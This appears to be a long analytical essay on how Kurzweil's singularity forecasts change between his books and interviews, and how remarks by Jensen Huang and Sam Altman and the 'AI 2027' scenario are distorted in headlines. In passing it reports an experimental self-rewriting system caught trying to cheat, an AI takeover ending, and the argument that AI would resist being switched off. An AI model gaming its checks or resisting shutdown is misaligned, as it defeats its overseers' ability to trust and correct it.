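Kurzweil starts from a chart of how many calculations per second a constant dollar can buy, plotted on a logarithmic scale so that steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The line has stayed roughly straight since 1939, while engineers moved from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits. Kurzweil calls the wider pattern the "law of accelerating returns" and says it occurs because each advance in computing makes the next one easier to design. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, a doubling every sixteen months.

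Kurzweil concedes that nobody can predict which project or company will succeed. In *The Singularity Is Near* and the questions and answers he published with it, he compares technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour is predictable even though the path of a single molecule is not. The comparison makes his law of accelerating returns seem better supported than it is, because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the behaviour of its molecules, whereas Kurzweil infers his law from past trends.

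Human-level AI needs software as well as computing power, and Kurzweil made forecasts for both. In 2005 he estimated that matching a human brain takes about 10^16 (ten quadrillion) calculations per second, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by 2020. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, with working models of every region by the mid-2020s. From these forecasts he predicted human-level AI by 2029, as judged by the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in a text conversation.

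The date of 2045 comes from a separate calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs from the book. Kurzweil projects that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy at least 10^17 calculations per second. The world will by then spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times that amount, so each year's new machines will perform at least 10^26 calculations per second, which he takes to be the capacity of all human brains combined. He places the singularity in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 alone will buy 10^26 calculations per second and a year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

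AI Impacts asks why Kurzweil sets the threshold for the singularity at a billion times all human intelligence. By his figures, factories in the early 2030s would already produce the equivalent of all humanity's brainpower every year, yet he says this is not profound enough to count. AI Impacts also points out that he never measures software progress in years, so nothing shows that the software would be ready on time.

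The calculation also depends on faster growth than the doubling every sixteen months that Kurzweil now reports. On the most generous reading of his figures for the early 2030s, the computing power that $1,000 buys has to grow a millionfold in about fifteen years, but doubling every sixteen months would increase it only roughly 2,400-fold. The 2005 argument therefore works only if the doubling time shortens.

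The meaning of "singularity" also changed between the books. In 2005 Kurzweil called the intimate merger of people with their technology "just the precursor" to the singularity, which would begin when machines redesigned themselves too quickly for unenhanced people to follow. In 2024 he describes people merging with AI and expanding their minds through the cloud, and writes, "This event is what I mean by the Singularity." Self-improving AI still appears, but as one development of the 2030s. Kurzweil kept the name and the date but, by Eden's distinction, moved from a singularity of machines to one of enhanced humans.

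According to the 2024 introduction, life will change for the better by 2045 if people can meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges, but "if we fail, our very survival is in question".

### How much smarter by 2045?

The gain in intelligence that Kurzweil predicts has shrunk over the years. In 2005 he expected the machine intelligence created in 2045 to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. IEET's *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* (2011) still gave a billionfold increase, for human-machine civilisation as a whole. In 2022 he told Fridman that people would multiply their intelligence "many millions fold", and the 2024 book is consistent with this. In 2025 he told TWiT that merging would make people "a million times smarter". He gave no figure on Science Friday. In a later summary published by the Lifeboat Foundation, people become only 1,000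 times more intelligent.

The 2005 figure of a billion compares one year's machines with the whole human race, whereas the later figure of a million compares an enhanced person with an unenhanced one. If everybody on Earth became a million times smarter, humanity's total intelligence would also rise a millionfold, a thousandth of the 2005 figure. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil combining the two comparisons, with people multiplying their "effective intelligence a billion fold by merging" with AI. None of the interviewers asked him which quantity he was multiplying.

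The thousandfold figure has at least two possible origins. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil expects that in the 2030s the artificial parts of people's minds will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological parts. In an earlier interview, *Kurzweil, Ray*, he said that by 2029 $1,000 of computing would be a thousand times more powerful than a brain. Moving either prediction to 2045 would produce the Lifeboat version. He may also have said "a thousand" in the conversation that Lifeboat summarises.

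Nobody can picture the difference between a thousandfold and a millionfold gain in intelligence, so the discrepancy may not change a listener's impression. It matters more for the date. In 2005 Kurzweil chose 2045 because his curve reached a billionfold gain that year. A smaller gain or a slower curve requires a new calculation, and none of the three interviews contains one. On Science Friday he said that cloud computing doubles in speed every year for the same money, which would give a factor of about two million between 2024 and 2045. The sixteen-month doubling in the book he was promoting gives about 55,000. Better software could make up the difference, and Kurzweil told Fridman that software gains multiply hardware gains, but he did not say by how much.

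### Evidence that changes in conversation

Kurzweil often tells a story about a conference held at Stanford around 1999 to assess his prediction of human-level AI by 2029. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said the experts' average estimate was a hundred years and 20% thought it would never happen. On Science Friday, he said about a thousand people came and "everybody agreed that this would happen", though not within thirty years. On TWiT in 2025, he said the audience was several hundred experts and he was the only person who had said thirty years. He gives the average as a hundred years in all three versions, but mentions the experts who said "never" only in the first.

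Kurzweil also changes his account of current expert opinion. The 2024 book distinguishes between a 2018 survey, in which AI experts expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060, and Metaculus, a public forecasting website whose consensus had reached 2029 by May 2022. He described the Metaculus forecasts to Fridman as polls of AI experts and concluded that "AI experts now basically agree with me". Metaculus users are a different group from AI experts, though they may be good forecasters, perhaps better than AI researchers. Of the five parts of a forecast, Kurzweil kept the event and date the same but replaced the evidence with something that sounds more authoritative.

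Kurzweil's estimate of the computing needed to match a person is harder to follow. On Science Friday he put it at "about a trillion calculations per second", a ten-thousandth of his 2005 figure. He may have meant a trillion per dollar. The best hardware he cited performed 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, and if that doubles every sixteen months, it reaches a trillion in just under four years, close to 2029. But then the computing in his 2005 estimate would cost $10,000, and it is unclear why human-level AI should arrive at that price and not at $1,000 or $10 million. Listeners would need the book's figures and some arithmetic to notice this problem.

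Kurzweil presented a forecast about medical progress as something already accomplished. Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a written summary of the ideas in the 2024 book, says AI "will soon" allow researchers to test billions of molecular sequences. In both the Fridman and Science Friday interviews, Kurzweil said Moderna had already sorted through billions of possibilities in two days to make its COVID-19 vaccine, and neither host questioned the claim.

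Kurzweil told both Science Friday and TWiT that computing per dollar had improved 75-quadrillionfold since 1939. The starting and finishing values in the first transcript give about 19 quadrillion, and those in the second give 7 quadrillion. The most likely explanation for the second discrepancy is that the speaker or the transcriber dropped a zero. Slips like these are harmless because the growth is enormous either way, but most of the other changes make the case sound stronger than it does in print. A handful of examples can't show whether that is a habit, and people often leave out the awkward parts of a familiar story without meaning to.

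### What the hosts asked, and what they left alone

Fridman got the most detail from Kurzweil about his prediction for 2029. Kurzweil said that a valid Turing test should last for hours and use a judge who understands what computers can and can't do. He expected a large language model to pass it, but said that the models of 2022 failed at chains of reasoning. One could work out how many legs ten elephants have, for example, and then get the answer for eleven wrong. His 2005 argument had relied instead on reverse-engineering the brain, and Fridman did not ask about the change. Kurzweil could defend keeping the date on the grounds that his method predicts overall progress and never depended on a particular technique. A sceptic could answer that if he kept the date after replacing its main software argument, the date was never based on that argument.

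Kurzweil also volunteered the qualification that the computing used to train leading AI models had been doubling every six months, faster than costs were falling, so developers had to invest more and more. Over four years, a six-month doubling multiplies computing by 256. If the computing a dollar buys doubles every sixteen months, cheaper hardware supplies only a factor of 8, and spending has to rise 32-fold to supply the rest. Companies can't increase spending that fast indefinitely, and an interviewer could have asked what happens to the forecast when they stop. Fridman had earlier asked whether Moore's law was dead, in a way that invited the answer "no", and he now moved on to what the singularity would feel like.

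Flatow had much less time but raised more physical objections. On Science Friday he asked whether AI would exhaust energy supplies, whether there were enough raw materials for the chips, and whether people could keep control. On materials, Kurzweil answered that growth had continued for 81 years and "We find the materials." He was using a past trend to answer a question about future limits. On energy, he said that solar and wind power were doubling every four years and would meet all energy needs in about ten years. At that rate, output would grow less than sixfold in ten years, so the claim holds only if solar and wind already supply more than a sixth of all energy. Flatow did not ask what share they supplied.

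On TWiT, the journalist Martineau asked what would prevent widespread economic disruption if AI could soon do practically everything people do and companies replaced their workers. Kurzweil replied, "Because we're merging with AI." But his timetable has AI matching human experts by 2029 and people connecting their brains to it in the 2030s, so workers could lose their jobs before the merger could protect them. None of the three hosts pointed this out, though Kurzweil later said that everyone would need some kind of stipend.

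He had been more careful with Fridman. Asked whether automation would be different this time, he said it depended on "how quickly we can merge" with AI. If powerful AI arrived and people had not enhanced themselves, he added, "that might be a negative scenario". He left out this important condition in his later answer to Martineau.

Kurzweil also changed his account of how the merger would happen. In 2022 he told Fridman that robots small enough to enter the brain would "really be necessary" for a fast enough connection, because devices such as Neuralink's implants carried too little information. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* quotes him describing the same plan, in which the robots travel through the brain's capillaries. In 2025 he told TWiT that the merger would not require surgery and that people wouldn't have to wear anything, then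 described virtual reality that they could put on and take off. Robots in the bloodstream might avoid surgery, but a headset can't expand a brain in the way the books describe. Laporte joked about an AI hat and did not ask how much information could pass in each direction.

Interviewers twice asked Kurzweil about probabilities, and he gave no number. Fridman asked how likely people were to merge with AI rather than be replaced by it, and Kurzweil talked about the history of work. In autumn 2024, another host mentioned Elon Musk's and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 20% chance of a bad outcome, and Kurzweil answered that fire both warms and burns people. When Laporte asked whether humanity would make it to 2045, Kurzweil said, "we're going to get to 2045", and turned to a chart of solar energy.

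In the three conversations, nobody asked about diminishing returns, which Chalmers ranked as perhaps the most serious objection, or what would make Kurzweil change a predicted date. Laporte came closest to asking about the gap between computing and intelligence when he asked whether AI had improved only because computing had. Kurzweil correctly answered that computing was necessary and that software mattered too, but he didn't say how much intelligence a given amount of either produces.

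### Books, interviews and the growth model compared

| Part | Kurzweil's books | Kurzweil's interviews | Growth model of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Machines redesign themselves (2005); people merge with AI (2024) | People merge with AI | Software progress speeds up, or fails to, once AI does the research |
| Date | 2029 for human-level AI, 2045 for the singularity | The same | None; the clock starts when AI can do all AI research |
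| Probability | No odds, though Kurzweil has a bet on 2029 | No odds, even when hosts asked | Depends on whether the exponent e is positive, which is uncertain |
| Conditions | People meet scientific, ethical, social and political challenges | Rarely stated; to Fridman, that the merger comes soon enough | Better software outruns the rising difficulty of new ideas |
| Evidence | The price of computing, plus many other trends | The same chart, expert opinion and Kurzweil's record | Past returns to AI research |

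The interviews convey the predicted dates accurately but the conditions attached to them poorly. They also define the singularity inconsistently. Kurzweil told Fridman that the singularity is where computers "change who we are", while BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* quotes him calling it the point "where we no longer have control of AI". Someone who came across only one of these definitions would expect either a personal transformation or a disaster, depending on which one.

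His prediction for 2029 has also grown. In the books it concerns the Turing test. On Science Friday he said that in 1999 he had predicted both the Turing test and AGI, and on TWiT he defined AGI as doing what an expert in every field can do, all at once. He has some basis for this in the 2024 book, where he argues that an AI able to pass the test would already exceed the best humans in most fields. But evidence that an AI can pass for a person doesn't establish that it can outperform every specialist.

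### One listener who merged the dates

In *Ray Kurzweil and Our Bright Future*, a post on a Leiden University student blog, a student describes hearing a podcast guest call Kurzweil a "good news guy". Feeling gloomy about the future, the student searched for his name and found that he was "known for predicting that the singularity will take place by 2029". The post then discusses a TED talk in which, according to NAB Amplify, Kurzweil gave 2045 as the date for a millionfold expansion of intelligence.

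The student had therefore combined the date of one forecast with the event of the other, even after watching a talk that could have corrected the mistake. The two are easy to confuse because both are Kurzweil's forecasts about AI overtaking people. The mistake could have come from a web page, from memory or from a typing slip, and one sentence in one student's post isn't evidence of how many other listeners make it. Hearing the forecast also didn't convince the student, who enjoyed Kurzweil's optimism but ended the post doubting that any of it was true.

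### A technical question from a business partner

Peter Diamandis asked the most demanding technical question in these interviews, although his ties to Kurzweil make him an unlikely critical interviewer. The two men founded Singularity University together, and Diamandis introduced Kurzweil to Google's Larry Page, who then hired Kurzweil. On the jacket of Kurzweil's 2024 book, Diamandis calls him "the greatest oracle of our digital age". The transcript of their autumn 2024 conversation, in *Ray Kurzweil*, opens with them reminiscing about all this.

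Diamandis then asked why the singularity should take until 2045. If AI reaches human level in 2029 and keeps doubling in power, he said, nobody would be able to predict anything by 2035. Kurzweil answered that machines beyond human ability would be remarkable, but would be like having more humans, which "is not the same thing as the singularity". He said the singularity won't happen until people merge with AI.

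The forecast is much clearer in this answer than in the other three interviews. The sixteen years between the two dates are mainly for connecting brains to computers, so progress in nanotechnology and brain implants is better evidence about the 2045 date than the speed of AI progress. Kurzweil mentioned that Neuralink had implanted its device in two paralysed patients, who could control a computer with it. That is an impressive medical result, but a long way from a millionfold increase in intelligence. In 2005 he expected nanotechnology, which the merger depends on, to mature in the 2020s. His 2024 book delays that to the 2030s but does not change the date of the merger.

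Diamandis asked Kurzweil whether there would be an intelligence explosion with a sudden takeoff. "No, but it's going to be exponential," he said. Kurzweil placed himself in the "slow school of the singularity", which expects exponential growth to continue without a sudden jump.

In the growth model of AI research, this is the case where e equals zero and every doubling takes as long as the last. That could be right, but it needs an argument. By 2029, on Kurzweil's definition, AI would match the best experts in every field, including AI research, and unlike human experts it could be copied. Those who expect an explosion think doubling times would then begin to shorten. Kurzweil himself wrote in 2005 of "an increasingly rapid redesign cycle", which describes a positive e. Diamandis did not ask whether or why Kurzweil had changed his mind, and turned instead to Musk's remark that Kurzweil's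 predictions were conservative.

A few minutes later he quoted Musk again, this time as saying that hardware and algorithms together were improving a hundredfold every year. Kurzweil agreed that large language models had managed something like that. At that rate, computing would improve a millionfold in three years, but Kurzweil expects a millionfold increase in intelligence to take until 2045. Both claims can be true only if intelligence grows far more slowly than the computing behind it, or if the merger holds it back. They discussed neither possibility, though either would substantially qualify an argument that begins with the price of computing.

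The technical questions brought out some points that were lost in the other interviews. A careful listener would learn that Kurzweil rejects a sudden takeoff, that his 2045 date depends on humans merging with machines, and that others use the word "singularity" to mean something else. The listener still wouldn't hear any odds, or a reason to expect the doublings to stay regular.

### What the format allows

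The length of the interviews made some of the better answers possible. Kurzweil's warning about a slow merger came more than forty minutes into the Fridman conversation, in reply to a follow-up about jobs. Long interviews also show that he is unsure about some basic matters, which a reader of his books' confident timelines could easily miss. When Laporte asked how people would get their AI connection and whether children would still go to school, Kurzweil said, "I'm really not sure about that." Asked whether governments should take responsibility for AI safety, he said he didn't have an answer.

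But interviewers do not necessarily use extra time to test the forecast. Much of Fridman's interview concerns consciousness, Kurzweil's late father, aliens and God. These are reasonable subjects, and many listeners probably prefer them to a discussion of exponents. Flatow covered energy, materials and control in a fraction of the time, but lacked time to follow up. Fridman seldom used his extra time to do so.

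Diamandis was the friendliest host and asked the best technical question, so friendliness is not the decisive problem either. A friend who knows the subject can ask for precision without seeming hostile. But friendship seems to discourage hosts from asking a second question when the first answer falls short. Diamandis also praised Kurzweil's accuracy rate of 86%, and Laporte attributed the same figure to "somebody." According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, the figure comes from Kurzweil's own grading of his predictions in 2010, and some independent estimates are much lower.

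All the 2024 and 2025 conversations helped to promote a book. Science Friday broadcast its segment eleven days before publication and offered an excerpt on its website, and Laporte told listeners he "couldn't recommend this book more highly". Kurzweil also works for Google, which Laporte disclosed on air. Moments later, Kurzweil advised people to use language models from large companies because those companies worry about their reputation and liability, and Laporte replied, "Good point." The advice may be sound, but it favours Kurzweil's employer, and Laporte could have said so. Without that reminder, some listeners may not have connected the disclosure to the advice.

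A host can have someone else challenge the guest. In StarTalk's *Gazing into the Future with Ray Kurzweil*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus plays devil's advocate throughout and reminds the audience that Kurzweil's predictions often conflict with mainstream projections. Similarly, the writer of a profile can interview critics separately. In *When Humans & Machines Merge*, Kushner quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who calls the singularity "a new religion". Kushner also reports asking Kurzweil whether he could be wrong. After a long pause, Kurzweil conceded that the singularity might take "a few years longer". That is little doubt for a forecast decades away, but more than he expressed in the other conversations.

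A critic in the studio would still struggle to check a figure about Moderna or a 1999 conference from memory. Publishing a transcript helps because anyone can compare it with the book afterwards, but transcripts need checking too. Fridman's gives Metaculus as "Meticulous", and TWiT's transcript of a 2025 interview has Kurzweil predicting that AI will match experts "by 2020", when he evidently said 2029.

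Few people will read the transcript of a forty-minute conversation when the programme publishes something shorter. TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, an AI-written and human-edited article about the 2025 interview, reports Kurzweil's dates, the millionfold gain and the 86% figure accurately enough, but leaves out both questions he said he couldn't answer.

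## How interview remarks become headlines

Kurzweil's forecast changed as he retold it, and a forecast can change again when other people report it. A reporter who needs one line from a two-hour recording has to decide where to cut, and an editor then has to fit that line into a headline. The cases below concern two chief executives, a widely read scenario and a magazine package, all prominent enough to leave a written trail from source to coverage. These cases can show how claims get altered but not how often, because I looked for altered claims and passed over accurate reports. Estimating the frequency would require counting both in a sample of ordinary coverage.

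### Jensen Huang and the billion-dollar company

In March 2026 Lex Fridman released an interview with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs chips for AI. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, AGI comes up nearly two hours in. Fridman agreed with Huang's earlier remark that any date for AGI depends on the definition, and offered a definition that he admitted might be ridiculous. AGI would be AI that could "essentially do your job", meaning start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. The AI would have to innovate, find customers, sell to them and manage a team. Fridman asked whether this was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away.

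"I think it's now," Huang said. "I think we've achieved AGI." When Fridman asked whether an AI could run such a company, Huang called it "possible" and noted that Fridman "didn't say forever". He said an agent might create a little app that a few billion people used for 50 cents, and that the business might close soon afterwards. He argued that most websites of the early internet boom were no more sophisticated than what OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, could now produce. Less than two minutes after saying AGI had been achieved, he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

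The claim had changed before any journalist reported it. Fridman asked about running a company worth a billion dollars, but Huang described an app that takes in a billion dollars, a surprise hit of a kind he said he could never have predicted. At 50 cents per customer, the app would need two billion customers, about a quarter of humanity.

Luck can produce a hit without general intelligence. If 100,000 agents each launch an app with a one in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, even though the typical agent has shown no talent for business. On this reading, Huang's two statements are consistent, because many attempts might produce one brief success but never an Nvidia. But this reading gives little support to the word "achieved". Huang named no AI that had built a billion-dollar company and gave only reasons to think that one could.

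Reporters quoted Huang accurately. In The Verge, Field (2026) used the headline *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘I think we’ve achieved AGI’*, with a line beneath it noting that he "seemed to slightly walk back the claim". Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Drops A Bombshell* used the same quotation, but its second paragraph gave Fridman's definition and its third explained that a company which later shut down would still meet it. Readers had to open the Benzinga article to learn what event Huang was talking about.

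Tom's Guide's *'I think we've achieved AGI'* gave readers the usual definition of AGI, not the one Fridman had given Huang. It also presented Huang's remark as a claim about AI that could do his job and run a "multi-trillion-dollar company". Fridman did begin with "your job", but he immediately lowered the bar to a billion-dollar company, and Huang said agents could not build a company like his.

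Fridman defined AGI in his question, so reporters who quoted only the answer left out the definition, and readers had to fall back on the usual meaning of AGI. Of the forecast's five parts, these reports kept the date ("now") and the modest "I think", but readers were left with a much larger event than the one Fridman had described.

A week later, Kahn (2026) restored most of the missing details in a Fortune article, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI’*. It includes Fridman's definition, Huang's point that the company need not last, and the "zero percent" remark. Kahn observes that few AI researchers would accept Fridman's test, since building a successful business may not require the full range of human mental skills.

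Kahn also cited evidence that Huang had not mentioned. Researchers at Google DeepMind had just proposed that an AI should count as AGI only if it at least matches the median person in ten areas, including perception, memory and social cognition. A team led by Dan Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety had scored existing models against a well-educated adult, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5, reached 57%. This evidence undercuts the ordinary reading of Huang's claim but doesn't bear directly on whether an agent could build a short-lived hit. Huang was also talking about the agents of March 2026, when GPT-5 was already seven months old.

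The article meant to correct this impression also altered Huang's words. Its headline drops "I think", a photo caption has him saying that "AGI has already been achieved", and the text later has him saying "AGI is achieved". The differences are small, but each one turns an opinion into an announcement. Kahn also places the "zero percent" remark "later in the same podcast", which makes it sound like a separate topic when it was part of the same exchange.

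Fridman told Huang on air that the statement would get a lot of people excited, and Kahn has no doubt that Huang knew what headlines would follow. Huang had a motive to exaggerate, because Nvidia gains when customers expect rapid progress in AI. But he also said that the agents had no chance of building Nvidia, which he probably would not have added if he were trying to exaggerate.

He then complained about other people's forecasts. He said AI researchers had predicted that computer vision would make radiologists redundant, and that this "alarmist warning" scared people away from a profession that now has a shortage. He gave no evidence that the warning had that effect. Hospitals' growing demand for scans, which he described in the same answer, could explain the shortage on its own.

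### Altman on AGI and the singularity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has commented on AGI and the singularity many times, but his statements do not show a clear progression. Kahn recounts a January 2025 blog post in which Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". That same month, rumours spread online that the company had already built it. Fortune (2025) reported his denial: "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." He blamed "Twitter hype", though his confident blog post may have contributed to the rumours.

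Altman's June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The rest of the essay is more cautious. Altman writes that people are "close to" building superintelligence but have not built it. Researchers already use AI to speed up AI research, which he calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but he adds that this differs from an AI updating its own code with full autonomy. In his account, the singularity "happens bit by bit" along a smooth curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

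The essay opens with the event horizon associated with Vinge, uses Good's feedback loop and ends on something like Kurzweil's curve. Altman may have had the physics in mind, which would fit the word "gentle", since a traveller can cross the event horizon of a large black hole without noticing anything unusual but can't return. The essay doesn't fit Vinge's meaning, because Altman predicts with some confidence what lies past the horizon. He suggests that useful robots may arrive in 2027 and that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes.

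The Debrief's *We Are Past the Event Horizon* reported in its headline that "the Singularity is Here", and in its text that intelligent machines now exceed human capabilities. Altman had written that AI systems were smarter than people "in many ways", so the article broadened his claim and changed the singularity's date from soon to now. The reporter had some excuse, because Altman's first sentence reads as if the singularity had already arrived. Altman, like Vinge in the abstract of his 1993 essay, had put the stronger version where hurried readers would see it first.

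Kahn (2025), also writing for Fortune, handled the essay more carefully by separating two of its claims. Altman might be right that we had passed the event horizon, but whether the singularity would be gentle was a separate question. Kahn's evidence was better than the essay's. It came from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental AI system that rewrites its own code. Its developers had caught it trying to cheat and wrote that preventing this needed more work.

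In early 2026, Altman told the writer of a Forbes profile, *The Alchemist of AI* (2026), that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that reaching AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though probably not a big one. *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026), a short post on The Verge, quoted both remarks.

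The claim and its retraction appeared in the same story, so readers could see both. A profile takes long enough to prepare that its subject can reconsider before publication, whereas a podcast guest who reconsiders a few days later depends on reporters to write a second article. Calling the claim "spiritual" is a weak correction, since nobody could show a spiritual statement to be false. The remark about breakthroughs is more useful because it adds a condition that the original claim lacked. Later in February, in New Delhi, Altman said AGI felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026).

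On July 25, 2026, the podcast *Relentless* released an interview in which Altman said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." Two days later, ABC News published *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). A local station, ABC7 San Francisco, ran its own version, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), and added his phrase "Awesome for the world" to the headline. Altman had introduced that phrase with "I think it's going to be", so the headline dropped both his hedge and the future tense.

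The ABC story explained the singularity as a "long-sought threshold" at which AI can improve itself, setting off progress that may be hard to control. The quotations from Altman don't mention a threshold. According to *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, he described a wildly steep exponential curve with no single turning point, which is almost the opposite of a threshold. Küstür (2026), in *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*, reported for Turkish readers that he did not mean the sudden, uncontrolled break of science fiction. Küstür also notes, as the ABC story does not, that the subject came up about 17 minutes into a 70-minute conversation on how to start a company.

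On another podcast that month, Altman said that AGI was very close and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to 龙's Chinese report *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*.

| When | Altman on AGI | Altman on the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Not built | |
| June 2025 | | "Past the event horizon" |
| February 2026 | "Basically" built, then only "spiritually"; later that month "pretty close" | |
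| July 2026 | Very close | "In the singularity" |
| December 2026 | | "On the eve of the singularity" |

In most accounts, including Kurzweil's, AGI comes before the singularity. In July 2026, Altman described the singularity as under way and AGI as still to come. This makes sense if by "singularity" he means only that technological change is accelerating. But then the remark is barely news, because a singularity in that sense has no moment of arrival to report.

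### "On the eve of the singularity"

Altman made the December remark in an episode of *The a16z Show*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, released on December 6, 2026. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying he thinks "the SF crowd is right", meaning people in San Francisco who believe the world is "on the eve of the singularity".

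When Altman said that we are on the eve of the singularity, he probably wasn't retreating from his statement five months earlier that it was already under way. In the more recent conversation, he also asked how people are "supposed to live through the singularity" and said that the strangest part of living through it so far was its effect on his sense of time. The second of these remarks appears in 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of the interview. Altman seems to use "in" and "on the eve" interchangeably, so a reporter who compared the two statements would find a change of forecast that he may never have intended.

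Coverage soon dropped the San Francisco crowd from Altman's quotation. 凤凰网 presents it in the headline and introduction as a flat statement that we are on the eve of the singularity. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI CEO says humanity on 'eve of singularity'* (2026) does much the same. Altman did agree with the crowd, so this is a simplification, but it removes a clue to his evidence, which was that the belief was common in the city where much of the AI industry works. The introduction by 凤凰网 also credits Altman with the idea that history no longer offers a reliable guide, a remark the host makes in the translated dialogue.

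In the interview, Altman described himself as a natural accelerationist who had reluctantly concluded that developers need common limits on how fast and how far recursive self-improvement may go. He said his "confidence interval" on nothing going wrong for people was "not super-high". The phrase sounds statistical but doesn't give a probability, since a confidence interval is a range of values. Stanciuc put both the singularity and the proposed limits in the headline, so even people who read only the headline would learn that the forecast came with a warning.

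Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, explains the remark to Newsweek's readers but changes it in several places. Sanders defines the singularity as a hypothetical turning point at which AI "transcends human control and comprehension", and describes an intelligence explosion as a process in which AI outpaces human intelligence and "develops a need for self-preservation".

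An intelligence explosion, as Good or Chalmers described it, does not include self-preservation. Some AI theorists argue that a system with almost any goal would resist being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. That is a separate claim about how advanced AI would behave, and AI could speed up AI research whether or not it is true.

Putting loss of control into the definition matters more, because it changes what Altman appears to have predicted. If the singularity is defined as the point where AI escapes human control, anyone who says we are on its eve is saying that people are about to lose control. But Altman was recommending limits so that people would keep control. Sanders also quotes him as saying that he cares more about people continuing "to thrive and be in control of the future". A careful reader could notice that the quotation conflicts with the definition,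 but couldn't tell that the definition wasn't Altman's.

Smaller changes affected the proposal itself. Altman said that space elevators and nanobots would "maybe" become possible, but Newsweek lists them "among his predictions". Sanders reports him saying that governments will need to limit how intelligent AI may become. Stanciuc reports that he asked AI companies to agree on limits, and in 凤凰网's translation he expects that society will eventually want a limit.

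Newsweek's version of the quotation about limits also omits the word "common", which makes the proposal look like ordinary caution. A company that slows down alone may lose to its competitors, and a common limit is meant to remove that fear.

The explainer also has merits. Sanders tells readers that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold and no set date, and that Altman declined to make a confident prediction even about 2029. Sanders adds that many researchers, none of them named, doubt that a fast takeoff is close, because of limits on computing power and energy and the complexity of the real world. These are the most useful lines in the piece, since they show readers that nobody could check whether the singularity is "near". They appear well below a headline that offers to explain what its nearness "means for you".

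In 2026, three news stories about Altman gave readers three definitions of the singularity. The ABC story defined it as the point where AI can improve itself, Stanciuc as the point where AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it, and Newsweek as the point where AI escapes human control. Only the ABC definition requires an intelligence explosion, and only Newsweek's makes the singularity a disaster by definition. Altman could have prevented some of this confusion by saying what he meant, and a reporter could have asked him or told readers that he had not said.

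### "AI 2027"

Forecasters sometimes write the misleading headline themselves. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a scenario that describes month by month how AI might take over AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity, and in the other, people notice the danger, slow down and keep control.

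AI 2027 was named for the year its authors considered most likely. A median forecast is different, because it gives the year by which a forecaster thinks the event is more likely than not. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and some of his co-authors expected a later date. By November 2025 he was saying "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty.

A forecast's most likely year can come years before its median year, the first year by whose end the event is more likely than not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 38% later or never. The most likely single year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 25%, and it doesn't pass 50% until 2029. Reports titled "AI 2027" and "AI 2029" could both describe this forecast honestly, but most readers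 would think they disagreed.

A detailed scenario is less likely than the general claim it illustrates, because every added event is another chance to be wrong. A story with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has an 11% chance of happening exactly as told. Scenarios are still useful because they give critics something definite to attack and are easier to remember than a table of percentages. But readers who mistake the story for the forecast will think the forecasters were far more certain than they were.

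A critic, El Louadi, made a similar mistake in the abstract of *Humanity in the Age of AI*. It says that "AI 2027" and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both assert that superintelligent AI "will almost certainly destroy or render humanity obsolete" within a decade. "Obsolete" might be stretched to cover the happier ending of "AI 2027", but its authors wrote two endings because they did not treat either as settled.

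Later in the paper, El Louadi compares the two works more accurately, giving the thesis of "AI 2027" as superhuman AI being "likely by 2027" and describing only the book as presenting its argument "as certainty rather than probability". "Likely" is still too strong for authors whose medians fell after 2027. Someone who read only the abstract would come away with a prophecy of near-certain doom, and this time the exaggeration came from the paper itself rather than from a journalist.

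The title also affects how people interpret revisions. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to about 2030 because progress was slower than the scenario described. Someone who knew only the title would think he was abandoning a failed prediction before the predicted year had begun. Forecasters should revise their dates as evidence comes in, but a year in a title makes each revision look embarrassing.

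### "Welcome to the Singularity"

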